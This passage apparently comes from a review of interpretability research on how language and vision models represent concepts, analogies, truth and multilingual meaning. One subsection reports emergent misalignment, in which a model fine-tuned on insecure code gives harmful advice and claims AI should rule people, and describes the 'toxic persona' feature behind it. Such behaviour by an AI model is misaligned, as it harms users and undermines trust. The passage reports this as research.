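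- For pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation with the ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.
- Sorting objects by the nearest category average gave the human category 91 per cent of the time.
- For ratings on a scale, such as how fast different animals are, the correlation with people was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, with a median of 0.82.

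On the odd-one-out task, however, the vectors predicted only 52 per cent of human choices. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could reach only about 68 per cent. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the human dimensions from the model's vectors, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape, all properties that text often leaves out.

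The result also depends on the prompt, since the vectors came closest to human judgements after the model had seen dozens of worked examples. According to the study, the model may not use these vectors when it writes ordinary text. They pass the readability test and much of the matching test, but have not passed the test of use.

### Typical and untypical members

People also rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with psychological data from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. It measured the models' vectors both at the input, where each word has a fixed vector, and in the hidden layers.

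To test broad categories, they grouped the vectors into clusters with k-means, which assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model from an earlier generation, scored 0.60, and fixed word vectors from the early 2010s did about as well as modern models. Broad categories can therefore be recovered from fairly simple statistics about which words occur together, so finding them in a large model is not evidence of anything more sophisticated.

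Items were ranked for typicality by the cosine between their vectors and their category's, for example between "robin" and "bird", and the ranking was compared with people's. Most of the larger modern models had correlations below 0.15 at the input, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that were best at separating the categories were even worse at ranking the items within them.

Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in how people and models trade compression against detail. For *N* items sorted into categories of sizes *n_c*, their measure is

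L = [log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n_c* log₂ *n_c*] + β × (average squared distance from each item to its category's centre)

The part in square brackets is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. It increases as categories become smaller and more numerous. The second part measures the detail lost by treating every member of a category alike, and β sets how much this loss counts. A lower total means the categories are more efficient.

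Suppose robin, sparrow, chair and table lie along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and β is 1. A single category takes 0 bits but has an average squared distance of 25.25, for a total of 25.25. Two categories, birds and furniture, take 1 bit and have an average squared distance of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Four categories take 2 bits and have an average squared distance of 0, for a total of 2. Birds and furniture is the most efficient choice because it has the lowest total.

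The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning. But the comparison favours the models, because k-means is designed to reduce the squared distances that the second part of the formula adds up. Almost any categories formed without reference to the model's representation space, including people's, would score worse.

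The typicality result is harder to dismiss, although it depends on one way of reading the vectors. A model could encode everything that makes a robin a typical bird, such as its size and ability to fly, without that information appearing in the angle between "robin" and "bird". LLaMA3-70B's success in ranking animals by speed and size suggests that hidden layers contain graded information that can be read along the right direction.

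### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions. A region is convex when anything between two instances of the concept is also an instance (*From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, 2024). A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a straight line across it passes through the hole. Gärdenfors's reasons include how people divide up colours and how easy convex regions are to learn. If two shades are both red, a learner can assume that the shades between them are red too.

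Assigning each item to its nearest prototype also makes categories convex. A flat boundary halfway between two prototypes separates the items closer to one from those closer to the other. Each category contains the items on its prototype's side of every such boundary, and a region defined this way is always convex.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in hidden layers in two ways. First, they took two inputs that the network assigned to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activation vectors, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The pair scored 0.9 if the network assigned nine of the ten points to that class. The second method allows for curved arrangements. They linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two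 members of a class, and calculated the share of inputs between them on that path that belonged to the same class.

Researchers found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical scans. Training a network further on a particular task generally made its regions more convex. After this training, networks tended to be better at recognising the classes whose regions had been more convex beforehand.

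Convexity makes a network's classes similar in form to human concepts, but it doesn't show that they have the same members. The classes in these measurements were the network's own decisions, so a network that grouped lizards with plants could have a perfectly convex "plant" region. Some convexity is also built in, because a classifier's final step usually divides the last layer with flat boundaries, which guarantees convex regions there. Only the results for earlier layers are therefore informative.

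### Texture and shape

The best-known difference between human and machine vision is that people recognized objects mainly by shape, while standard image classifiers in 2019 relied more on texture. That year, Geirhos and colleagues tested both on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while the classifiers mostly answered "elephant". A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs by relying on texture, because things with elephant skin are nearly always elephants.

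This experiment measured the networks' answers, but their hidden layers contain information that the answers don't show. Mahner and colleagues found dimensions for round, box-like and tube-like objects in VGG-16, an older network of the kind that favours texture. So such networks encode some aspects of shape, even if texture has more influence on their answers.

The difference has probably narrowed since 2019, but it has not disappeared. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) cites evidence that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors. But *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that when shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture. This tests similarity rather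 than naming, so a model that has learned to name objects by their shape could still fail it.

### Reorganising a network to fit human judgements

Lampinen and Greff's article introduces a method from Google DeepMind for correcting such differences, published in *Nature* in November 2025. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, set out to make a network's distances follow the human hierarchy, in which two dogs are very similar, a dog and a fish less so, and a dog and a truck hardly at all. The human choices in THINGS cover too few pictures to retrain a large network directly, so the method has three steps:

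1. Take a strong vision model and learn a transformation *x*′ = *Wx* + *b* of its activation vectors that makes its odd-one-out choices match people's. The original network stays unchanged. The result is called the teacher.
2. Use the teacher to judge millions of new triplets, drawn from a much larger collection of pictures. Each triplet has two pictures from one broad cluster and one from another.
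3. Retrain other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving their weights far from their original values.

The teacher learns probabilities as well as choices, so it should be uncertain where people disagree. To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The table shows how often the models and individual participants each chose the same picture as most people.

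| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models already did well at the boundaries between categories. Their main weakness was in comparisons between broad categories, where the worst of them did barely better than chance. After retraining, they agreed with the majority more often than individual participants did, which is possible because a majority vote averages out personal quirks. The retrained models' uncertainty also correlated with how long people took to decide. The correlation was about 0.5 for the broad comparisons, up from almost zero in the original models.

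Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the models on the same kind of task. Other tasks provide better evidence. When the models had to learn new classes from one example each, retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. On natural photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, it raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that a perfect match with people may not be desirable, because human judgements contain errors and may vary between cultures.

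The models needed retraining, which suggests that ordinary training does not produce the human hierarchy by itself. A classifier improves by telling similar breeds of dog apart, and gains little from placing dogs closer to fish than to trucks. In one of the original models, lizards were close to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. But the transformation in the first step raised the teacher's accuracy on human choices to 62 per cent, out of a possible 67, without changing the network. Such a transformation can only reweight and recombine what the activation vectors contain, so the teacher, at least, must already have encoded much of what people use to sort objects, but given it too little weight in its distances.

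## Are concepts and relations reused from one task to another?

Similarity judgements show how a network arranges its concepts, but not whether it uses the same concept in different tasks. Reuse can mean two things. A network may use one feature in several tasks, as when a feature for Spanish helps it both identify the language of a passage and name an author who wrote in that language. It may also apply one relation to new items, as when it uses the same mechanism to get from Japan to Tokyo as from France to Paris. Analogies depend on this second kind of reuse.

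### The parallelogram rule

In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve an analogy by completing a parallelogram in a space of concepts. Forty years later, Mikolov and colleagues applied the same idea to word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. To find the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man", we calculate king − man + woman and look for the nearest word, which is famously "queen".

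Suppose man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 0.2), king at (3, 0.1) and queen at (3, 0.6). Then king − man + woman = (3, 0.3). That point is 0.2 from king and 0.3 from queen, so the nearest word is "king". The rule gives "queen" only because the standard procedure excludes the three input words from the possible answers.

Real word vectors behave much the same way. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in Evaluating Semantic Spaces Using Word Analogies*, found that when the input words were not excluded, the nearest word was usually one of them. He also found that ignoring the first pair and taking the nearest neighbour of the third word worked well for some relations, such as singular and plural nouns, because "cats" is already close to "cat". Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) reached similar conclusions in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, and found that the rule works best when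 the answer is already close to the starting word.

The exclusion has also misled people about bias. Word vectors became notorious for completing "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse". Nissim and colleagues pointed out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020) that the procedure cannot return "doctor", which often ranks first when it is allowed.

But a wrong answer does not prove that the relation is missing. In the example, woman − man is (0, 0.2) and queen − king is (0, 0.5). These offsets point in the same direction, and the rule fails only because the second is two and a half times as long as the first. Comparing the offsets across many pairs is therefore better than counting correct answers.

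### Why word statistics produce parallel offsets

Nobody tells the training algorithm about gender or royalty, so the parallel offsets must come from the text. The usual explanation starts with the probability p(*x* | *w*) that a word *x* appears near a word *w*. Suppose "throne" appears near "king" 20 times in 10,000 and near "man" once, and near "queen" 40 times and near "woman" twice. Both ratios are 20. If the ratios match in this way for every *x*, then taking logarithms gives

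log p(*x* | king) − log p(*x* | man) = log p(*x* | queen) − log p(*x* | woman)

A vector listing these logarithms for every word *x* would therefore satisfy king − man = queen − woman exactly. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that a common training method for word vectors in effect compresses a table of such logarithms into a few hundred numbers per word. The compression keeps the offsets roughly parallel.

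*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the ratios should match. It treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, which independently affect which words appear near it. Parallel offsets follow mathematically from this assumption. The model also explains why the analogy survives even after researchers remove from the training text every passage in which the related words, such as "king" and "queen", occur together. Each word's attributes still affect which words appear near it in the remaining text.

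Some relations can't be represented by adding a fixed vector. Goodfire notes that language models arrange the months in a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts. On a circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. The offsets for "next month" average to zero, so the parallelogram rule doesn't work. But every step is a turn of 30 degrees, which a matrix can express.

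### Reading relations with a matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices inside language models. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", let *s* be the activation vector for a subject (Miles Davis) at a middle layer, and *o* the final-layer vector from which the model chooses its next word ("trumpet"). They test whether one formula works for every musician:

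*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

For each of eight known examples of the relation, they calculate the Jacobian from *s* to *o*, as in the J-lens, and the constant term left over. *W* is the average of the Jacobians, and *b* is the average of the constant terms. The factor β corrects for *W*'s tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

As a toy example of what *W* does, suppose the first number in a musician's vector stores the instrument, with 1 for trumpet and −1 for guitar, and the second stores the birthplace. Miles Davis is at (1, 2) and Cat Stevens at (−1, −1). A matrix that keeps the first number and sets the second to zero sends them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the result contains the instrument but not the birthplace. Adding a fixed vector to both would leave their difference in birthplace unchanged. We can also run the matrix backwards to change Davis's instrument. The difference from his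 answer to Stevens's is (−2, 0), and adding that to Davis's vector gives (−1, 2), a guitarist with Davis's birthplace.

The researchers ran both tests on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 2021 model, and counted only facts the model already answered correctly. In almost half of the relations, the formula gave the model's own answer for more than 60 per cent of new subjects. Adding a fixed vector did much worse, so the parallelogram rule poorly describes how the model recalls facts. Edits like the one to Miles Davis succeeded even more often than the formula's predictions, which shows that the model uses the information the matrix extracts.

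The same matrix can also recover the true answer when the prompt is misleading. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J nearly always repeated the mistake. On almost 12,000 prompts of this kind, the model's own output ranked the true answer first 2 per cent of the time. The formula, applied to the activations for each prompt's subject ("England" in this example), ranked it first 54 per cent of the time.

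Linear methods worked poorly for other relations. For "company CEO", none matched GPT-J's answer more than 6 per cent of the time, although the model correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The methods did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers found the same spread in the newer model OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 per cent for a country's capital to 7.5 per cent for a person's father. They then built a readout that uses no information about any particular relation, only the prompt "… is known for" and a set of similar subjects, such as other countries. It ranks words by how strongly the subject's vector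 promotes them as the model's output. The higher it ranked a relation's answers, the better the linear formula worked for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

On this account, the formula works when the subject's vector already carries the answer prominently. To check this, the researchers let the model write freely about each subject, and it mentioned a city's country 96 per cent of the time but a person's father only 11 per cent. The matrix for "capital of" may therefore only find the capital among the facts that earlier layers have already attached to the country's name, rather than work it out from the country. The model would still be reusing a common format in which every country's capital is stored in the same place.

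High scores can also be easy to get. The formula did better than expected at predicting which university a person attended, but only the first word, or part of a word, of the answer counts, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer began with "University". Rohweder and colleagues also chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they used for scoring, so their percentages are probably somewhat too high.

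### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a relation from a few examples. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", it answers "slow". Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a single vector, which they call a function vector, can carry much of what the examples convey. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, use the same method, which has three steps:

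1. Run many prompts with correct examples and record the average output of each attention head, a component that passes information between words.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the relation. Replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

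The researchers then add the resulting vector to the activations at a middle layer while the model reads a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →". If the vector carries the relation, the model becomes more likely to output "slow".

A function vector sets the task, and the model's remaining layers carry it out. This is why function vectors work for opposites, while an offset between word vectors, which moves a word directly to its answer, does not. If adding an offset *v* took "hot" to "cold" and "cold" to "hot", then adding it twice would lead back to the start, so *v* would have to be zero.

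The vectors are fairly specific. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the translation vector's direction from three small models, translation got worse, while scores on standard tests of other skills changed by at most one or two percentage points. But their measure of translation is lenient, because it tracks how far the correct word moves up the model's list of candidates. A move from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement, even though the model still wouldn't output the word. The vector also leaves out part of the task, since it promotes translations into several languages at once, not only the one in the examples.

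Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector, a close relative of the function vector, carries only about as much information as one well-chosen example. They predicted that task vectors would fail for mappings too complex to fit into a single example, and they found such failures in real language models.

### Does a truth probe work on new tasks?

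If a network uses one feature in several tasks, a probe trained on one task should work on the others. Truthfulness is a popular test case because a probe that could distinguish true statements from false ones on any subject would be useful.

Early results were encouraging. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements about one topic, such as which country a city is in, and found that the probes often worked on other topics. Steering along a probe's direction could make a model treat false statements as true.

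Negation caused trouble, and Bürger and colleagues (2024) traced the reason in *Truth Is Universal*. They found two relevant directions. One separates true from false in every sentence, while the other reverses for sentences that contain "not". Suppose the vectors are as follows:

| Statement | Vector | Score with *w* = (1, 1) | Score with *w* = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
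| False, without "not" | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, with "not" | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Both directions separate true from false equally well in statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements may learn (1, 1). It then scores every negated statement 0 and can't tell true from false. A probe trained on both kinds of statement learns (1, 0), which works for all four. The network had the general feature in both cases, but the narrow training set mixed it with something else, so poor transfer does not by itself show that a network lacks a shared feature.

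Azizian and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct, each on a different kind of task. The probes did not transfer to other tasks, and their directions had little in common. When training forced each probe to rely on only a few neurons, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different neurons. Training on mixtures of tasks did not solve the problem, although mixed training does solve it for negation.

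One group of studies measures whether a sentence is true, and the other measures whether a model has answered correctly, which also depends on where that model tends to go wrong. A slip in long division and a misremembered date may look quite different in the model's hidden layers. It would therefore be reasonable to believe that models have a fairly general feature for the truth of simple statements but no general feature for their own mistakes.

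Even if a probe worked on every task, the network might not use the feature in all of them, as Gurnee and colleagues found with the Spanish passage.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, or training a trained model further on a small set of examples, is a more direct test. If two tasks depend on the same feature, training the model on one should also change how it performs the other.

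In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about a fifth of its answers were harmful, such as dangerous advice or claims that AI should rule over people. This broad effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but the user requested it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not on a general loss of ability.

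To find the cause inside the model, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after fine-tuning of this kind (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One of the features that had grown stronger, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced the bad behaviour, and steering a fine-tuned model away from it reduced the behaviour.

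The label could be wrong, as with any feature from a sparse autoencoder, but other evidence does not depend on it. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction by taking the average difference between the activations for bad and good answers in one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction also suppressed the bad behaviour in versions of the model trained on other harmful material, so training on different narrow datasets had strengthened much the same direction.

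The likely explanation is that a model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument already represents the kind of character who would do harm. Strengthening that representation makes flawed code more likely in one step, whereas learning to write flawed code only in this setting takes more adjustment. This result is the best evidence that a single internal feature can affect many tasks, since researchers have both read the feature and used it to change behaviour. It is less clear that sharing a feature across tasks makes the network well organised. A programmer might say that writing insecure code and giving dangerous advice are separate matters, which a well-organised network would keep apart.

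### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues studied two networks that drew the same picture of a skull in very different ways. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one regularity through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that ordinary training produces both problems, even in large models.

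*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) uses the function *y* = |*x*| as an example. A network can compute it as *k*(ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)), where one weight, *k*, sets the slope on both sides of zero. It can also produce the same outputs with *a* ReLU(*x*) + *b* ReLU(−*x*), where *a* and *b* both equal 1. Suppose we then train both versions to double the slope, using only positive values of *x*. In the first version, *k* becomes 2, which doubles the slope on the negative side too. In the second, *a* becomes 2 but *b* stays at 1, because nothing in the network links the two weights.

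Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks on one side of the function towards a new slope and back, and then checked the untrained side. Networks built by hand around the symmetry kept the original function much better than networks trained from random weights. The same was true of the Picbreeder networks when they drew images. The advantage disappears if the new training target is incompatible with the symmetry, and training can break the symmetry if the new slope is too different from the old one.

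Evidence of fracture in language models comes mainly from odd failures. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but made mistakes doing the same with the words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Studies of models' internal workings also suggest fracture. One network trained on the board game Othello kept track of the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating what numbers of about that size add up to.

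The behavioural examples are hard to interpret. Replacing words in a sentence is arguably a different task from replacing numbers in a list, because grammar favours certain words. GPT-4 also passes the test of adding up animals that GPT-3 failed. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training coverage can hide a fracture without repairing it, as in the copied skull. That is true, but it lets them count failures as evidence for the hypothesis without counting successes against it, so the matter can only be settled by looking inside the network.

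Looking at single neurons can also mislead, because a network may be organized in a way they don't reveal, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Suppose two neurons have the activations (*p* + *q*, *p* − *q*), where *p* tracks a sentence's grammar and *q* its meaning. Silencing either neuron damages both grammar and meaning, but removing the direction (1, 1) leaves (*q*, −*q*), in which the meaning is intact. In one kind of network trained on several simple tasks, Saha and colleagues could not disable one of two tasks separately by removing neurons, which gave a separation score of 0. Removing combinations of neurons raised the score to 0.47. They also found separate combinations for content and style in vision models, and for grammar and meaning in language models.

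Kumar and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They examined other combinations of neurons in the copied skull network and changed its weights in random directions, and still found disorder. The results of Saha and colleagues also mainly concern entanglement. They show that a network can keep two different functions separate, but each function might still exist in several copies.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides more direct counter-evidence. It trained transformers to predict sequences produced by several hidden processes. Two independent processes with three states each have nine joint states, so tracking their joint probabilities takes eight independent numbers, while tracking each process separately takes four. The transformers learned the separate form, even when they had enough room for the joint one. The sequences were artificial, with clean divisions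 built in, and it is not yet known how far the result extends to ordinary text, where few things are so independent.

Fracture also depends on how a network is built. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but gave it new random weights and trained it as usual. This time, some of the inner layers became symmetrical. The share of weights that could be changed slightly without making the picture unrecognisable peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and fell quickly on either side. The experiments covered only small networks that draw pictures. If the finding carried over to large language models, some of a model's concepts would be better organised than others, because the model has one depth for everything it learns.

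It may also be possible to train networks directly to have more orderly layers. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the researchers behind the fracture hypothesis, add a second network to compress the first one's activations. The first network has to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more orderly layers.

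They also tested it on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. An ordinary transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Until then, it had in effect only memorised answers. With the added network, the typical transformer learned to solve new examples about 12 times sooner. So gradient descent can find a general rule when something rewards regularity, at least where there is a single exact rule to find.

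## Do different languages share the same internal concepts?

The English word "dog" and the French word "chien" have the same meaning but share no letters. If a language model represents both in the same way, its hidden layers must encode something closer to a concept than to a spelling. Translating the input is a demanding version of the reuse test because it changes every word at once.

But "in the same way" could mean several things. The two words' activation vectors could be identical. They could share some features and have others that occur in only one language. Or they could differ by a consistent shift, so that the step from "dog" to "chien" is the same as the step from "book" to "livre", which would be the parallelogram rule with language in place of gender.

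### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching. Researchers run a network on two prompts, copy an activation vector from the first run into the second, and let the second run finish. If the output changes, the copied vector must have contained the information that changed it.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of word translations and then a new word to translate. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers took the vector at the very end of the "book" prompt, where the model is about to answer, and copied it into the same place in the "lemon" prompt. They did this at one layer at a time, and the answer depended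 on the layer:

| Layer | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | unchanged | unchanged |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | unchanged | changed |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | changed | changed |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied vector apparently contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word to translate. The researchers could also change the concept and keep the language by copying vectors from the position of the German word to the position of the French one, at a chosen layer and all later layers. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

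These results don't show whether the model has a single concept BOOK or separate German and French ones, with a translation routine for each pair of languages. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages, and inserted the average.

Suppose the model represents BOOK as (3, 0), and German adds (0, 1), Dutch adds (0, 2) and Russian adds (0, −3). The three vectors are (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, −3), and their average is (3, 0), which is still BOOK. If each language instead had an unrelated vector for BOOK, such as (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), the average would be (0, 0), which represents nothing in particular.

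The averaged vector worked, and it made the right Chinese word more probable than a vector from a single pair of languages did. The same happened in several other models. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not produce this gain. When the researchers inserted averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for a definition, Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as good as those it wrote for ordinary words.

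Part of the gain may come from removing ambiguity. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *When Meanings Meet*, which repeated the experiment with far more words and had native speakers check the answers. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and their model sometimes chose the fruit. Averaging over other languages, which usually have different words for the two meanings, moved the answer to "attorney". That counts as an improvement when the answer key has "attorney", although the model has not become better at translating.

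This explanation accounts for some of the improvement but not for why an average over languages is usable at all. The choice of words is a bigger limitation. Dumas and colleagues used about 40 simple concepts in their main experiments, and they note that they did not test words tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Do the models think in English?

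Earlier work suggested that the shared concepts might simply be English words. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens. The logit lens takes the table that the model uses to turn its last layer's activations into word scores and applies it to earlier layers.

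When the model translated French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The last layer correctly gave 花. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no suitable word in the first 40 layers, mostly English words in the next 30, and Chinese words only in the last 10.

One view is that the model translates everything into English, works in English and translates the answer back. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) attributes this view to Zhao and colleagues (2024), who also found that a Chinese version of Llama worked mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. They proposed that the dominant language of the training text becomes the model's working language.

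Wendler and colleagues instead interpret the middle layers as representing concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. An example with three-number vectors shows how this could happen. The first number represents the concept FLOWER, the second the language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and the third all other information. The word table contains (0.8, −0.6, 0) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for 花. A middle-layer vector of (1, 0, 3) then scores 0.8 for "flower" and 0.6 for 花, so the lens shows "flower" even though the vector's language number is zero. If the last layers change the vector to (1, 1, 0), "flower" scores 0.2 and 花 scores 1.4, so the top word becomes 花.

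As evidence, they measured how closely the activations line up with the model's word vectors, on a scale where a typical word scores 100 per cent. The figure was about 20 per cent in the middle layers, where English dominated, and rose to about 30 per cent only in the last layers, where Chinese took over. If the middle layers had been producing English words the way the last layers produce Chinese ones, we would expect a rise there too.

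The averaging experiment does not decide between the two readings. If the model had already turned all five words for "book" into English, their average would also be English and would work just as well. Körner and colleagues ran a more useful comparison on EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European languages. They inserted either a concept vector taken from a purely English prompt or an average over other languages, excluding English. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the average did as well as the English vector or better, which is hard to explain if the model works in English. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the English vector came from a single pair of languages and had no averaging to remove ambiguity. Still, together with Wendler and colleagues' measurements, the result makes a shared space with an English bias the more likely explanation.

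### Shared features and circuits

Patching moves whole activation vectors, so it cannot show which features the languages share. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses from input to output. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages and led to a shared feature for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word for "large" the model produced. In his blog entry *27th March 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that these similar circuits hint at an intriguing level of generalization.

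*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. Equivalent questions in different languages ran through the same internal circuits, and the researchers could switch the output language by changing a small set of features in the final layers. Like the patching results, this suggests that the network represents the choice of language separately from meaning, although, as is usual with such features, they may be artifacts of the method used to find them.

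In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that many languages with very different structures also share representations of grammatical concepts. Changing these representations had predictable effects on both text in a single language and translations.

Languages differ in their grammar, though. English verbs have past-tense endings, for example, and Chinese verbs don't. *The Same but Different* compared the two languages and found that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process that both languages have, and additional, language-specific parts for processes that only one language needs, such as adding verb endings.

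### When the shared space appears

A model might begin with separate concepts for each language and merge them later. Körner and colleagues tested this by repeating the patching experiment at 26 points in the training of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM. They used 256 pairs of nouns and averaged each concept over dozens of language combinations, for example 42 when translating from French into English.

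From early in training, the inserted average produced the right word about as often as ordinary translation did, or more often, for most language pairs. Vectors from English prompts did not start working much before the mixed averages did, so there is little evidence that languages begin with separate concepts that merge late in training. The measurements could still have missed a brief stage of separate concepts at the very start, because EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens and the measurements were about 150 billion tokens apart on average.

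The shared space kept improving after it appeared. Wrong answers were more often near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than complete failures. The amount of training text in each language also mattered. Inserting a concept helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. The most frequent words mostly worked from early on, while some rare ones hardly ever did.

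For most of EuroLLM's training, its parallel texts mostly paired other languages with English. In the last tenth, it received parallel texts in many languages. Its translations then improved, especially for languages with less training text, such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. The researchers think the new parallel texts helped align these languages, but the same phase contained much more high-quality text, so the cause is uncertain. They tested only nouns, and they cite evidence that function words, such as "the" and "of", are often specific to one language.

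A balanced mixture of languages may not be best for getting a model to share concepts across them. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model may form more robust abstractions by first learning one language in depth, and then extend those abstractions to other languages. With a balanced mixture, it might start with separate abstractions for each language and never merge them. EuroLLM is not a test of this idea, because English made up half of its text for most of training.

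### Translating without a routine for each pair

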